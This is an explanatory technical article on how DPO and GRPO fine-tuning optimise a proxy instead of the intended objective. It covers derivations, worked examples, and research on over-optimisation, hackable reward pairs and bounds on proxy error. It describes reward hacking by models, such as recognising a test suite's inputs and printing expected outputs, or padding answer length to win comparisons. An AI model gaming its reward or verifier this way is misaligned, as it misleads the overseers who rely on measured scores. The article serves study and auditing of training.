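# Proxy optimisation in DPO and GRPO: how the trained objective departs from the intended one

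## What DPO and GRPO optimise, and what it stands in for

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are methods for fine-tuning large language models. Fine-tuning adjusts a model that has already learned to predict text so that its answers become more useful, safer or more often correct. DPO trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which people or another model have marked the better answer. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely.

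DPO and GRPO cannot directly optimise the intended objective, J, which is whatever the people training the model want its answers to achieve. They instead optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the place of J. J and the proxy often rise together at first and diverge later, so anyone who runs or audits such training needs to know at which step this can happen.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a simpler alternative to the two-stage procedure then used to learn from preferences. That procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model, which predicts preferences as a score, and then runs reinforcement learning against that score. On a summarisation task judged by GPT-4, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF at its best setting. *DeepSeekMath*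 (Shao and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO a year later. GRPO raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the competition benchmark MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%.

GRPO then spread quickly. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes its popularity to its efficiency and to the success of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and trains with a GRPO variant called DAPO. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) lists DeepSeek-R1-Zero among the models trained with GRPO, and the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) adds SWE-RL, which repairs software. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) use it for mathematical reasoning with tools. The evidence for DPO's use is less specific. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) says that companies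 and the open-source community both use it, but names no models. Most of this evidence concerns research practice and does not show how the strongest commercial models of 2026 are trained.

### The shared goal

Write x for a prompt and y for an answer. A language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible answer, and in this role it goes by the name of policy. Suppose a reward r(x, y) measures how good an answer is. The goal behind both methods is then

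$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model at the start of this stage of training. KL(π‖π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy shifts probability onto answers that were improbable under the reference model. A larger coefficient β strengthens the penalty, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

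The main reason for the penalty is that the reward r is a stand-in for the intended objective. If r were exactly right, the penalty would be odd, since nobody training a chatbot cares how far the model has moved for its own sake. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty in the DPO paper. A learned reward is accurate only on answers like those it was fitted to, so the policy has to stay near them, and a policy with no penalty can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

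If a true reward r\* scored every answer exactly as the intended objective requires, J would be the average of r\* over the policy's answers. But r\* is a theoretical device. The DPO paper supposes that a hidden reward of this kind generates people's choices, and notes that nobody has access to it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) likewise starts from a reward that "is never observed". In practice, people have a finite list of choices, or a check, such as comparison with a known final answer, that covers one aspect of quality on one kind of task.

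Human judgements are expensive to collect, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed so many that they replaced the human judges with a large reward model and treated its score as the true reward. Experiments in this field that report a "true" or "gold" reward usually do something similar. They can show what happens when a model is trained on an imperfect copy of a known target, but not how well that target matched what people wanted.

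### How DPO turns preferences into a loss

DPO's derivation begins with an assumption about how people choose. The Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, makes the chance of preferring one answer depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. The two-stage procedure first fits a reward model by choosing the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable under this formula. It then maximises the shared goal using those scores.

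DPO avoids the second stage because the shared goal has an exact solution. For any reward r, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this π\* into the goal. After some rearranging, the goal for one prompt becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π\*). The policy enters only through the divergence, which cannot fall below zero and reaches zero only when π equals π\*.

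Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the reference model and rewards 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the formula gives optimal probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, so the third answer goes from least likely to most likely. At β = 10, they are about 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, close to the reference model's. At β = 0.1, the third answer has a probability above 0.999. If its reward of 2 was a mistake, the damage therefore depends heavily on β.

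The next step runs the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which anyone with the trained and reference models can compute. The second term cannot be computed in practice because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, but it is the same for all answers to one prompt. In the three-answer example at β = 1, the implicit rewards are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 each reduced by 1.03. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between rewards, so this shift cancels.

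What remains is a formula for preferences written entirely in terms of policies. Replace the unknown optimal policy with the model in training, π_θ, write y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, and ask for the model that makes the recorded preferences most probable. The result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

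At the start of training, the model equals the reference, both implicit rewards are zero, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, on every pair. Suppose training then doubles the probability of a preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the default in the original paper, the modelled chance of the recorded preference rises only from 50% to about 53%. To reach 90%, the ratio between the two probabilities has to change by a factor of roughly 3.5 billion. Small changes per token can add up to a factor that large, because the probability of a long answer is a product over hundreds of tokens (the word fragments from which the model builds text). Still, the loss can reward very large changes in the probabilities of whole answers. Each step gives most weight to pairs whose implicit rewards are in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit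 rewards, so it does not fix the probability of either answer.

DPO doesn't sample answers from the model during training or compute an average reward over them. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes DPO from methods such as GRPO, since DPO replaces the expected-reward objective with a different one. DPO is linked to the shared goal through its derivation, which rests on two assumptions.

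DPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) surveys how real preferences depart from it. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, typically because a different quality decides each comparison, and no assignment of rewards can reproduce such a cycle. Different annotators also want different things, and pairwise choices alone do not reveal which kind of annotator made each one. In both cases DPO still produces a model, but the single reward that the model expresses is a compromise that may match no one's judgement.

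The other assumption is that the model can represent any distribution over answers. The closed-form optimum is the best among all conceivable policies, whereas a real network has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are prompts and answers, and the equivalence with the two-stage procedure can fail when the optimum lies outside its range. (The proof also needs π_ref to give every answer some probability above zero.)

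### How GRPO turns scores into an update

GRPO still uses reinforcement learning, but it needs fewer computing resources than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm before it. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward, and compares each step of an answer against that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and compares the policy's answers with each other.

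One round goes as follows. A frozen copy of the current model, π_old, writes a group of G answers to a prompt; *DeepSeekMath* used 64. A reward model, or a verifier such as a test suite or an answer checker, gives each answer a reward r_i. The algorithm then converts rewards into advantages,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

and assigns the same advantage to every token of answer i. (The original report also tries a version that scores each reasoning step separately.) Finally it adjusts the model to raise

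$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big].$$

Here |y_i| is the length of the answer in tokens, ρ_{i,t} is the probability of token t under the new model divided by its probability under π_old, and D_{i,t} is a token-level estimate of the divergence from the reference model. The clip function limits ρ_{i,t} to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. The cycle then repeats with new answers from the updated model.

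For a group of four answers to a mathematics problem, a verifier that compares each final number with the known solution might give rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and so is the standard deviation under Vojnovic and Yun's definition, which divides by G. The advantages are therefore +1, −1, −1 and +1. At the first update the new and old models are the same, so every ratio is 1, and the update makes the tokens of answers 1 and 4 more likely and those of answers 2 and 3 less likely.

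Clipping matters if the algorithm takes several steps on the same four answers. With ε at 0.2, a token in answer 1 stops adding to the objective once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token in answer 2 stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. *DeepSeekMath* took a single step per batch of fresh answers, so the probability ratios were 1 and clipping had no effect. If all four answers had received the same reward, every advantage would have been zero and only the reference penalty could have changed the model.

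Suppose answer 4 reached the right number through a faulty argument, and the people training the model want sound arguments. Answer 4 is then an accepted error, a wrong answer that the verifier marks as correct. The table compares the advantages GRPO computes with those a perfect judge would have produced.

| Answer | Verifier's reward | Advantage used | Intended reward | Advantage under the intended reward |
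|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |

When the verifier passes a faulty answer, GRPO reinforces that answer as strongly as a sound one, although it should discourage it. The sound answer also receives less credit than it deserves. Changing the learning rate or clip range cannot correct this, because the error is in the verifier's reward, not in the calculations that follow.

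The reference penalty is the most visibly changed part of GRPO in practice. *DeepSeekMath* set its coefficient β to 0.04. *AgentMath*, *Reasoning Curriculum* and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* leave the penalty out, the first two to encourage exploration. They maximise measured reward without explicitly penalising distance from the starting model, so the outcome depends more on the quality of the reward.

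### Proxy gap, over-optimisation and reward hacking

The proxy gap is the proxy's value minus the value of J for the same model, with both on the same scale. Reward models' scores have an arbitrary zero point, so the difference between two reward models' raw scores is meaningless. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the untrained policy averaged zero, set the variance of the gold scores to 1, and rescaled the proxy's scores so that the preference probabilities they implied matched the gold model's as closely as possible. They could then read the difference as the amount by which actual reward fell short of predicted reward.

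Over-optimisation is training past the point at which J peaks. Aouad and colleagues define it in nearly the same way, as the regime in which more proxy reward means strictly less true reward. Gao and colleagues observed it with reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

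The gap between the proxy and the true reward can widen without any over-optimisation. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are both normally distributed around zero with the same variance. The true reward then averages 1 among answers that the proxy scores at 2, and 2 among answers that it scores at 4. Selecting the higher-scoring answers doubles the gap from 1 to 2, but it also doubles the true reward. Gao and colleagues work through this case and note that it can never make the true reward decline. The true reward did decline in their experiments, so something beyond simple noise must have contributed. A widening gap is therefore a reason for an auditor to measure J again, but is not yet proof of harm.

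Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy without serving J. The term describes what the model does, whereas over-optimisation describes the course of a training run. For example, a model hacks its verifier if it learns to recognise a test suite's inputs and print the expected outputs without solving the problem. J can still rise in the meantime if the model is also learning to solve other problems properly. Few proxies in use could rule out such behaviour in advance. Aouad and colleagues recount a 2022 result by Skalse and co-authors that, except in trivial cases, a proxy that cannot be hacked must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward.

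The definition of hacking is easy to apply to GRPO because the verifier or reward model is separate from the policy. An auditor can hold the scorer fixed, watch the score rise, and read the highest-scoring answers. DPO's only reward is the implicit one, β log π_θ/π_ref, which changes whenever the policy changes. Every policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, so it makes little sense to say that a policy exploits that reward.

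Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, therefore call reward hacking "not well-defined" for DPO and its relatives. Performance still suffered in their experiments on models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. With GPT-4's verdicts in place of J, it rose and then fell as training moved the model further from the reference. They also cite earlier work in which DPO-trained models kept writing longer answers after the extra length had stopped helping them win comparisons. That looks much like hacking that exploits the annotators' habits. Over-optimisation is the safer term for DPO, since detecting it requires only an outside measurement of J at several points in a run.

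### Where a gap can enter

A proxy can differ from J because the reward or the preferences express the wrong thing. Annotators may favour confident or lengthy answers that J does not favour, and a verifier may accept a correct number with a bad argument, as in the group of four above. More data of the same kind does not fix this, and stronger optimisation makes it worse. A million comparisons from annotators who like long answers only give a more precise estimate of that preference.

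Estimation from finite data is a separate source of error, present even when every label is honest and every annotator wants exactly what J requires. A reward model has seen some thousands of comparisons and must score answers unlike any of them. Aouad and colleagues put a ceiling on what limited data can support. In their model each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and M comparisons are available. Whatever the training method, the average gain in true reward over the starting policy cannot exceed

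$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where K is the allowed divergence KL(π‖π_ref) and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm makes the ceiling rise very slowly. With p set to 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ, and 300,000 comparisons allow 5.2σ: three hundred times the data for a ceiling one third higher. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further movement from the reference model cannot raise the ceiling on true reward, although the proxy may keep rising.

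The independence assumption is strong, since it means that comparing two answers gives no information about similar ones, whereas real reward models do generalise. The formula's constants are therefore less reliable than its shape. The shape held up in the paper's experiments, where the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. In those experiments, models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from labels supplied by a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

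DPO has its own form of the estimation problem. The recorded pairs cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, and Rafailov et al. (2024) argue that many different policies can fit the same pairs equally well, including some that put substantial probability on answers nobody compared.

The training formula can also cause errors, even with a correct reward and unlimited data. Gopalan and colleagues show that when the model cannot represent the ideal policy, the DPO loss can have its minimum at a policy with a lower true reward than the starting model, even on infinitely many preferences that follow Bradley–Terry exactly. Vojnovic and Yun find that GRPO training settles at policies that do not have the form π_ref·exp(r/β), partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and partly because of how it computes the penalty. GRPO would therefore miss the optimum of the shared goal even with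 a perfect reward. Changing the formula can remove such errors, but cleaner labels or a better verifier cannot. In Vojnovic and Yun's analysis, for example, removing the division and penalising KL(π‖π_ref) directly makes the settled policies match those of the standard objective again.

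## Judging a proxy before training

Before a run starts, an auditor can sample answers from the reference model, score them with the proxy, and pay for careful judgements of the same answers. The difficulty is that training will produce a different mix of answers from the one in the sample. Several mathematical results bear on how far conclusions from the sample carry over. They concern the proxy and the policies that could maximise it, so they apply to DPO and GRPO alike. (For DPO, the proxy is the reward that best fits the recorded preferences.)

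A proxy's errors do damage when they change which answers training favours, so their average size is a poor guide to how harmful they are. A proxy that scores every answer five points too high does no damage, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a constant error is also harmless when a system samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

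### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the standard formal definition. Write r̂ for the proxy reward and Ĵ(π) for its average over a policy's answers. The proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

$$\hat J(\pi) < \hat J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi) > J(\pi').$$

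A proxy and a true reward are an unhackable pair on a set of policies if the set contains no two policies π and π′ such that moving from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

The paper's running example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone (true reward 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true reward 2). A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either always clean a given room or never clean it. The same proxy becomes hackable if the robot may act at random. Cleaning only the attic, 60% of the time, scores 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning the kitchen, and the attic half the time, scores 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the true reward. The first policy therefore ranks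 higher on the proxy even though its true reward is lower.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Their theorem applies to any Markov decision process (a model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions) with finitely many states and actions, where every state is reachable. The set of policies must contain an open set, meaning that it includes some policy and every other policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy in it the same value, then they rank all the policies in the set identically. The result still holds when the set is restricted to policies that score close to the proxy's maximum, because the restricted set also contains an open set.

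For a language model answering one prompt, the result follows because J and Ĵ are both sums of the answers' rewards, weighted by the policy's probabilities. Unless the two rewards agree up to a positive scale factor and a constant, some small transfer of probability between answers raises one sum and lowers the other. This argument applies to the idealised policies in DPO's derivation, which can take any distribution over answers. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so the set of policies it can represent contains no open set. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover real networks, but nothing guarantees that the proxy is unhackable for them either.

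The theorem shows that a harmful change of policy exists, but not that training will make it. Take three answers with true rewards 0, 1 and 2 and proxy rewards 0, 1.1 and 2. A policy that always gives the second answer has a proxy value of 1.1 and a true value of 1. A policy that gives the first answer 48% of the time and the third 52% of the time has a value of 1.04 on both. Switching from the mixed policy to the first one raises the proxy value and lowers the true value, so this pair of rewards is hackable. Yet maximising the proxy leads to the third answer, which also has the highest true reward. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability does not show whether the trained policy performs well or badly. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) reserve "hacking"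 for cases where the proxy's optimum is worse by true reward than some alternative.

The theorem does not apply to finite sets of policies, such as the saved checkpoints of a run. Skalse and colleagues conclude that, for any true reward, such a set has some unhackable proxy that neither ties all the policies nor ranks them exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by requiring that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, do not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, the counts always lie on a line, and if the true reward prefers one policy, a proxy that does not tie them must either match that order or reverse it. The paper also derives the original theorem from a broader account of when two measures of value can disagree. It extends this account to agents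 trained in imperfect simulators, where even a finite set of policies offers no general guarantee.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares just two policies, the proxy's optimum and the reference. This is often the useful comparison for an auditor, who in practice worries that the trained model scores higher than the reference model on the proxy but is actually worse.

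### When pushing on the proxy helps

A simple formula gives the direction in which true reward moves. Let π_β be the optimum of the shared goal for one prompt when training uses the proxy, so that π_β is proportional to π_ref·exp(r̂/β). Lowering β pushes harder on the proxy. As 1/β rises, the logarithm of each answer's probability changes at a rate equal to its proxy reward minus the current average, and therefore

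$$\frac{dJ(\pi_\beta)}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(\hat r, r).$$

True reward rises as long as proxy and true reward have a positive covariance among the answers the policy currently gives. The three-answer proxy above is safe along this path because it puts the answers in the right order, so the covariance cannot be negative under any distribution over them.

Gao and colleagues used the case of independent Gaussian error to explain why a widening gap need not mean harm, and this case can be solved exactly in terms of β. Suppose that under π_ref the true reward V and the error X are independent, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy is V + X. The factor exp((V + X)/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), each of which shifts its own variable's mean by 1/β and leaves the variance at 1. The proxy's average therefore rises by 2/β and the true reward's by 1/β, so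 the proxy gap is 1/β. Each shift adds 1/(2β²) to KL(π‖π_ref), for a total of 1/β², so the gap equals the square root of the divergence.

| β | KL(π‖π_ref), in nats | Proxy reward | True reward | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The gap grows without limit, and so does the true reward. At a given β, the policy achieves exactly the same true reward as one trained on V itself, but with more divergence. At a divergence of 16 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural), the true reward is 4, whereas a perfect proxy would have given √32, or about 5.7.

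True reward can fall only if the proxy's error is related to quality. Even then, it cannot rise and then fall, as Gao and colleagues observed, if the variables are jointly normal. Reweighting by exp(r̂/β) shifts their means without changing their covariance, so true reward either always rises or always falls. A turning point requires a proxy that scores common answers accurately but misjudges the higher-scoring answers that replace them.

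Wahi gives an example small enough to check by hand:

| Answer | Probability under π_ref | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The reference model's true reward is 0.31. As β falls, probability first moves from answer a to answers b and c, and true reward rises to about 0.67. Probability then moves to d and e, and true reward falls to 0.40 at β = 0.05 and to 0.10 as β approaches zero. Under the reference model, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.93. An auditor who sampled from that model would judge the proxy excellent, because the two answers it overrates make up only 4% of the sample. With a second proxy, which overrates the common answer a, true reward falls from the start.

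*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true reward along such a path either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Those conditions would justify stopping at the first peak, but without them true reward can rise again after falling. For example, suppose four answers have proxy scores 0, 1, 2 and 3, true rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1, and reference probabilities proportional to 1, e⁻¹⁰, e⁻³⁰ and e⁻⁶⁰. The true reward is about 0.99 at 1/β = 15, 0.01 at 25 and 0.99 again at 35.

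### How far a measured error can grow

Suppose the auditor has measured the proxy's root-mean-square error on answers from the reference model. Write e(y) = r̂(y) − r(y) for the error on an answer and w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) for the factor by which training has changed its probability. The proxy gap under the trained policy is the average of w·e over the reference model's answers. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares, so

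$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]} \;=\; \sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\;\cdot\;\mathrm{RMS}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(e).$$

The chi-squared divergence χ²(π‖π_ref) is defined as the average of w² under π_ref, minus 1. The inequality holds however π was obtained, provided that π gives no probability to answers that π_ref could never produce.

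Suppose the measured error is 0.1 and training moves all the probability to one answer that had a reference probability of 0.001. For that answer w is 1,000, so the average of w² is 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000. The bound is therefore √1,000 × 0.1 ≈ 3.16, which means the error after training can be at most about 32 times the measured error. A proxy reaches this bound if it overrates that answer by 3.16 and is exact everywhere else. Its measured error is then √(0.001 × 3.16²) ≈ 0.1, and its error after training is 3.16.

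The same example shows a limit of auditing by sampling. A random sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of missing an answer that has probability 0.001, in which case the auditor would measure an error of zero. Judging the sampled answers more carefully cannot reveal a failure that is not in the sample, but searching for high-scoring answers might.

When all the errors lie in an interval of width M, KL gives a simpler guarantee. Wahi shows that training can then change the average error by at most M√(KL(π‖π_ref)/2). The average can never change by more than M, so this bound is informative only when the KL is below 2 nats. Moving all the probability to an answer with reference probability 0.001 gives a KL of 6.9 nats, so the bound doesn't help there.

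Both results are upper bounds, and distance from the reference model does not by itself measure harm. In another of Wahi's examples, the reference model gives three answers equal probability. All three have a true reward of 0, but the proxy scores the second answer 1 and the others 0. A policy with probabilities 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 is 0.28 nats from the reference and has a gap of 0.15. A policy with probabilities of about 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 is 0.013 nats away but has a gap of 0.4, because it gives the overrated answer more probability.

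### Rare answers with very large errors

The proxy gap can be very large even when the KL divergence is small, if some rare answers have extreme errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed rewards, whose probability of exceeding a level t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at). If the proxy's scores under the reference model are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any target average score and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget. If the true reward is not heavy-tailed, its average under such a policy must approach the reference model's as the budget shrinks to zero, so the policy can have a very high proxy reward with almost no real improvement.

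The proof constructs the policy by giving a total probability of g/t to answers that score above t, which raises the proxy by about g. The KL divergence from the reference is at most about (g/t)·log(1/P), where P is the reference probability of scoring above t. If P falls like e^(−t), the logarithm is t and the bound stays at g. If P falls like 1/t³, the bound is 3g·log(t)/t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. In that case, a proxy gain of 10 at t = 1,000,000 requires less than 0.0005 nats of KL divergence.

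A single answer can have much the same effect. Suppose an answer has a reference probability of one in a million and the proxy overrates it by 1,000. Moving 1% of the probability to that answer costs

$$0.01\,\log\frac{0.01}{10^{-6}} + 0.99\,\log 0.99 \;\approx\; 0.092 - 0.010 \;=\; 0.082 \text{ nats}$$

and adds 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 to the proxy. In the shared goal, β would have to exceed about 120 to make this move unprofitable. The χ² divergence of the same move is about 100. It registers the change because it averages the probability ratio itself, which is 10,000 for this answer, whereas KL averages the ratio's logarithm, which is 9.2.

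A model with a limit on answer length has finitely many answers, so its rewards cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as heavy-tailed in effect if a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range of scores it takes. Errors far below 1,000 can also matter when β is small. At β = 0.1, a one-in-a-million answer matches the combined weight of the ordinary answers in the optimal policy if its proxy reward is 1.4 higher than theirs. At *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04, a difference of 0.55 is enough. Training may not find such an answer, since GRPO can only reinforce answers that it samples.

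Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of two real reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, have heavy tails. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores looked light-tailed and the larger model's were ambiguous. On 16,000 sequences written by a chat model, the larger model's scores looked close to normal. A search for adversarial sequences also found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about two fairly small reward models from 2024, but the search covered a minute part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and the results are weak evidence about later reward models.

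Light tails do not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that true reward grows without bound as β approaches zero, as in the Gaussian case, if true reward has no upper limit and the error is both light-tailed and independent of it. If Gao and colleagues' reward models were also light-tailed, the decline in their experiments probably occurred because the errors were not independent of true reward.

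Even an error that averages zero at every level of quality can make a proxy unreliable at high scores. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is standard normal and the error has variance 4 for answers whose true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is zero for the rest. Almost all the highest proxy scores then belong to these mediocre answers with large positive errors. The paper gives the limiting true reward as 0, but the calculation gives 1, because the better answers within that range are more likely to reach a high proxy score. Either limit is finite, whereas without the error the true reward would keep rising with the proxy score.

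### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Requiring independence is too strict for a learned reward, and requiring exact agreement on the ranking of policies is stricter still. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) instead require the proxy and the true reward to have a positive correlation c on the behaviour of a base policy, which a designer can plausibly check. Training on the proxy then counts as reward hacking if the resulting policy has a lower true reward than the base policy. The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never sensible proxies, and the base policy's true reward sets the threshold for failure. This definition is narrower than the one given earlier, which does not require J to fall.

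Let σ and σ̂ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference policy. For single answers to prompts, their main theorem reads

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c}\left[\frac{\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right].$$

The argument is similar to that for the error bound above. When both rewards are rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the proxy equals c times the true reward plus √(1 − c²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. Training can raise the remainder's average by at most √χ², so the remainder contributes at most √(1 − c²) · √χ² to the proxy's gain. Subtracting this amount from the proxy's gain and dividing by c gives a lower bound on the gain in true reward.

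In the Gaussian case, c is 0.71. At β = 2, the theorem guarantees a true gain of 0.19, and the actual gain is 0.5. At β = 1, only one nat from the reference model, the guarantee is −0.53, although the true reward has risen by 1. For Wahi's five answers, moving all the probability to answer e raises the proxy by 2.1 standard deviations, but the theorem subtracts 5.2, so even a correlation of 0.93 does not guarantee a gain. The guarantee is therefore informative only when it is positive, because the true reward can rise or fall when it is negative.

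*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against the worst true reward that has the stated correlation c with the proxy. Its penalty depends on both χ² and the policy's average proxy reward. The average matters because the part of the shift that raises proxy reward cannot also go into errors uncorrelated with the proxy. Counting that part only once raises the guarantee in the Gaussian case at β = 2 from 0.19 to about 0.23. The auditor still has to know c, and estimating it from a sample that misses rare failures will give too high a value.

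Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five settings. In the language-model setting, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. In another setting, a policy gave insulin to simulated diabetic patients, and the proxy put too much weight on cost. The table gives the median and standard deviation of the true reward over five runs.

| Training | Language model | Insulin control (thousands) |
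|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 | −599.0 ± 1.6 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | 16.81 ± 0.27 | −73.4 ± 8.3 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on actions | 16.94 ± 0.07 | −74.8 ± 11.8 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions reached | same as above | −47.6 ± 0.6 |

For the language model, having some penalty mattered far more than which one. The difference between KL and χ² is smaller than the spread among the KL runs. The figures also overstate how well both penalties would work in practice, because each uses the strength that gave the best true reward, and nobody could select that strength without access to the true reward.

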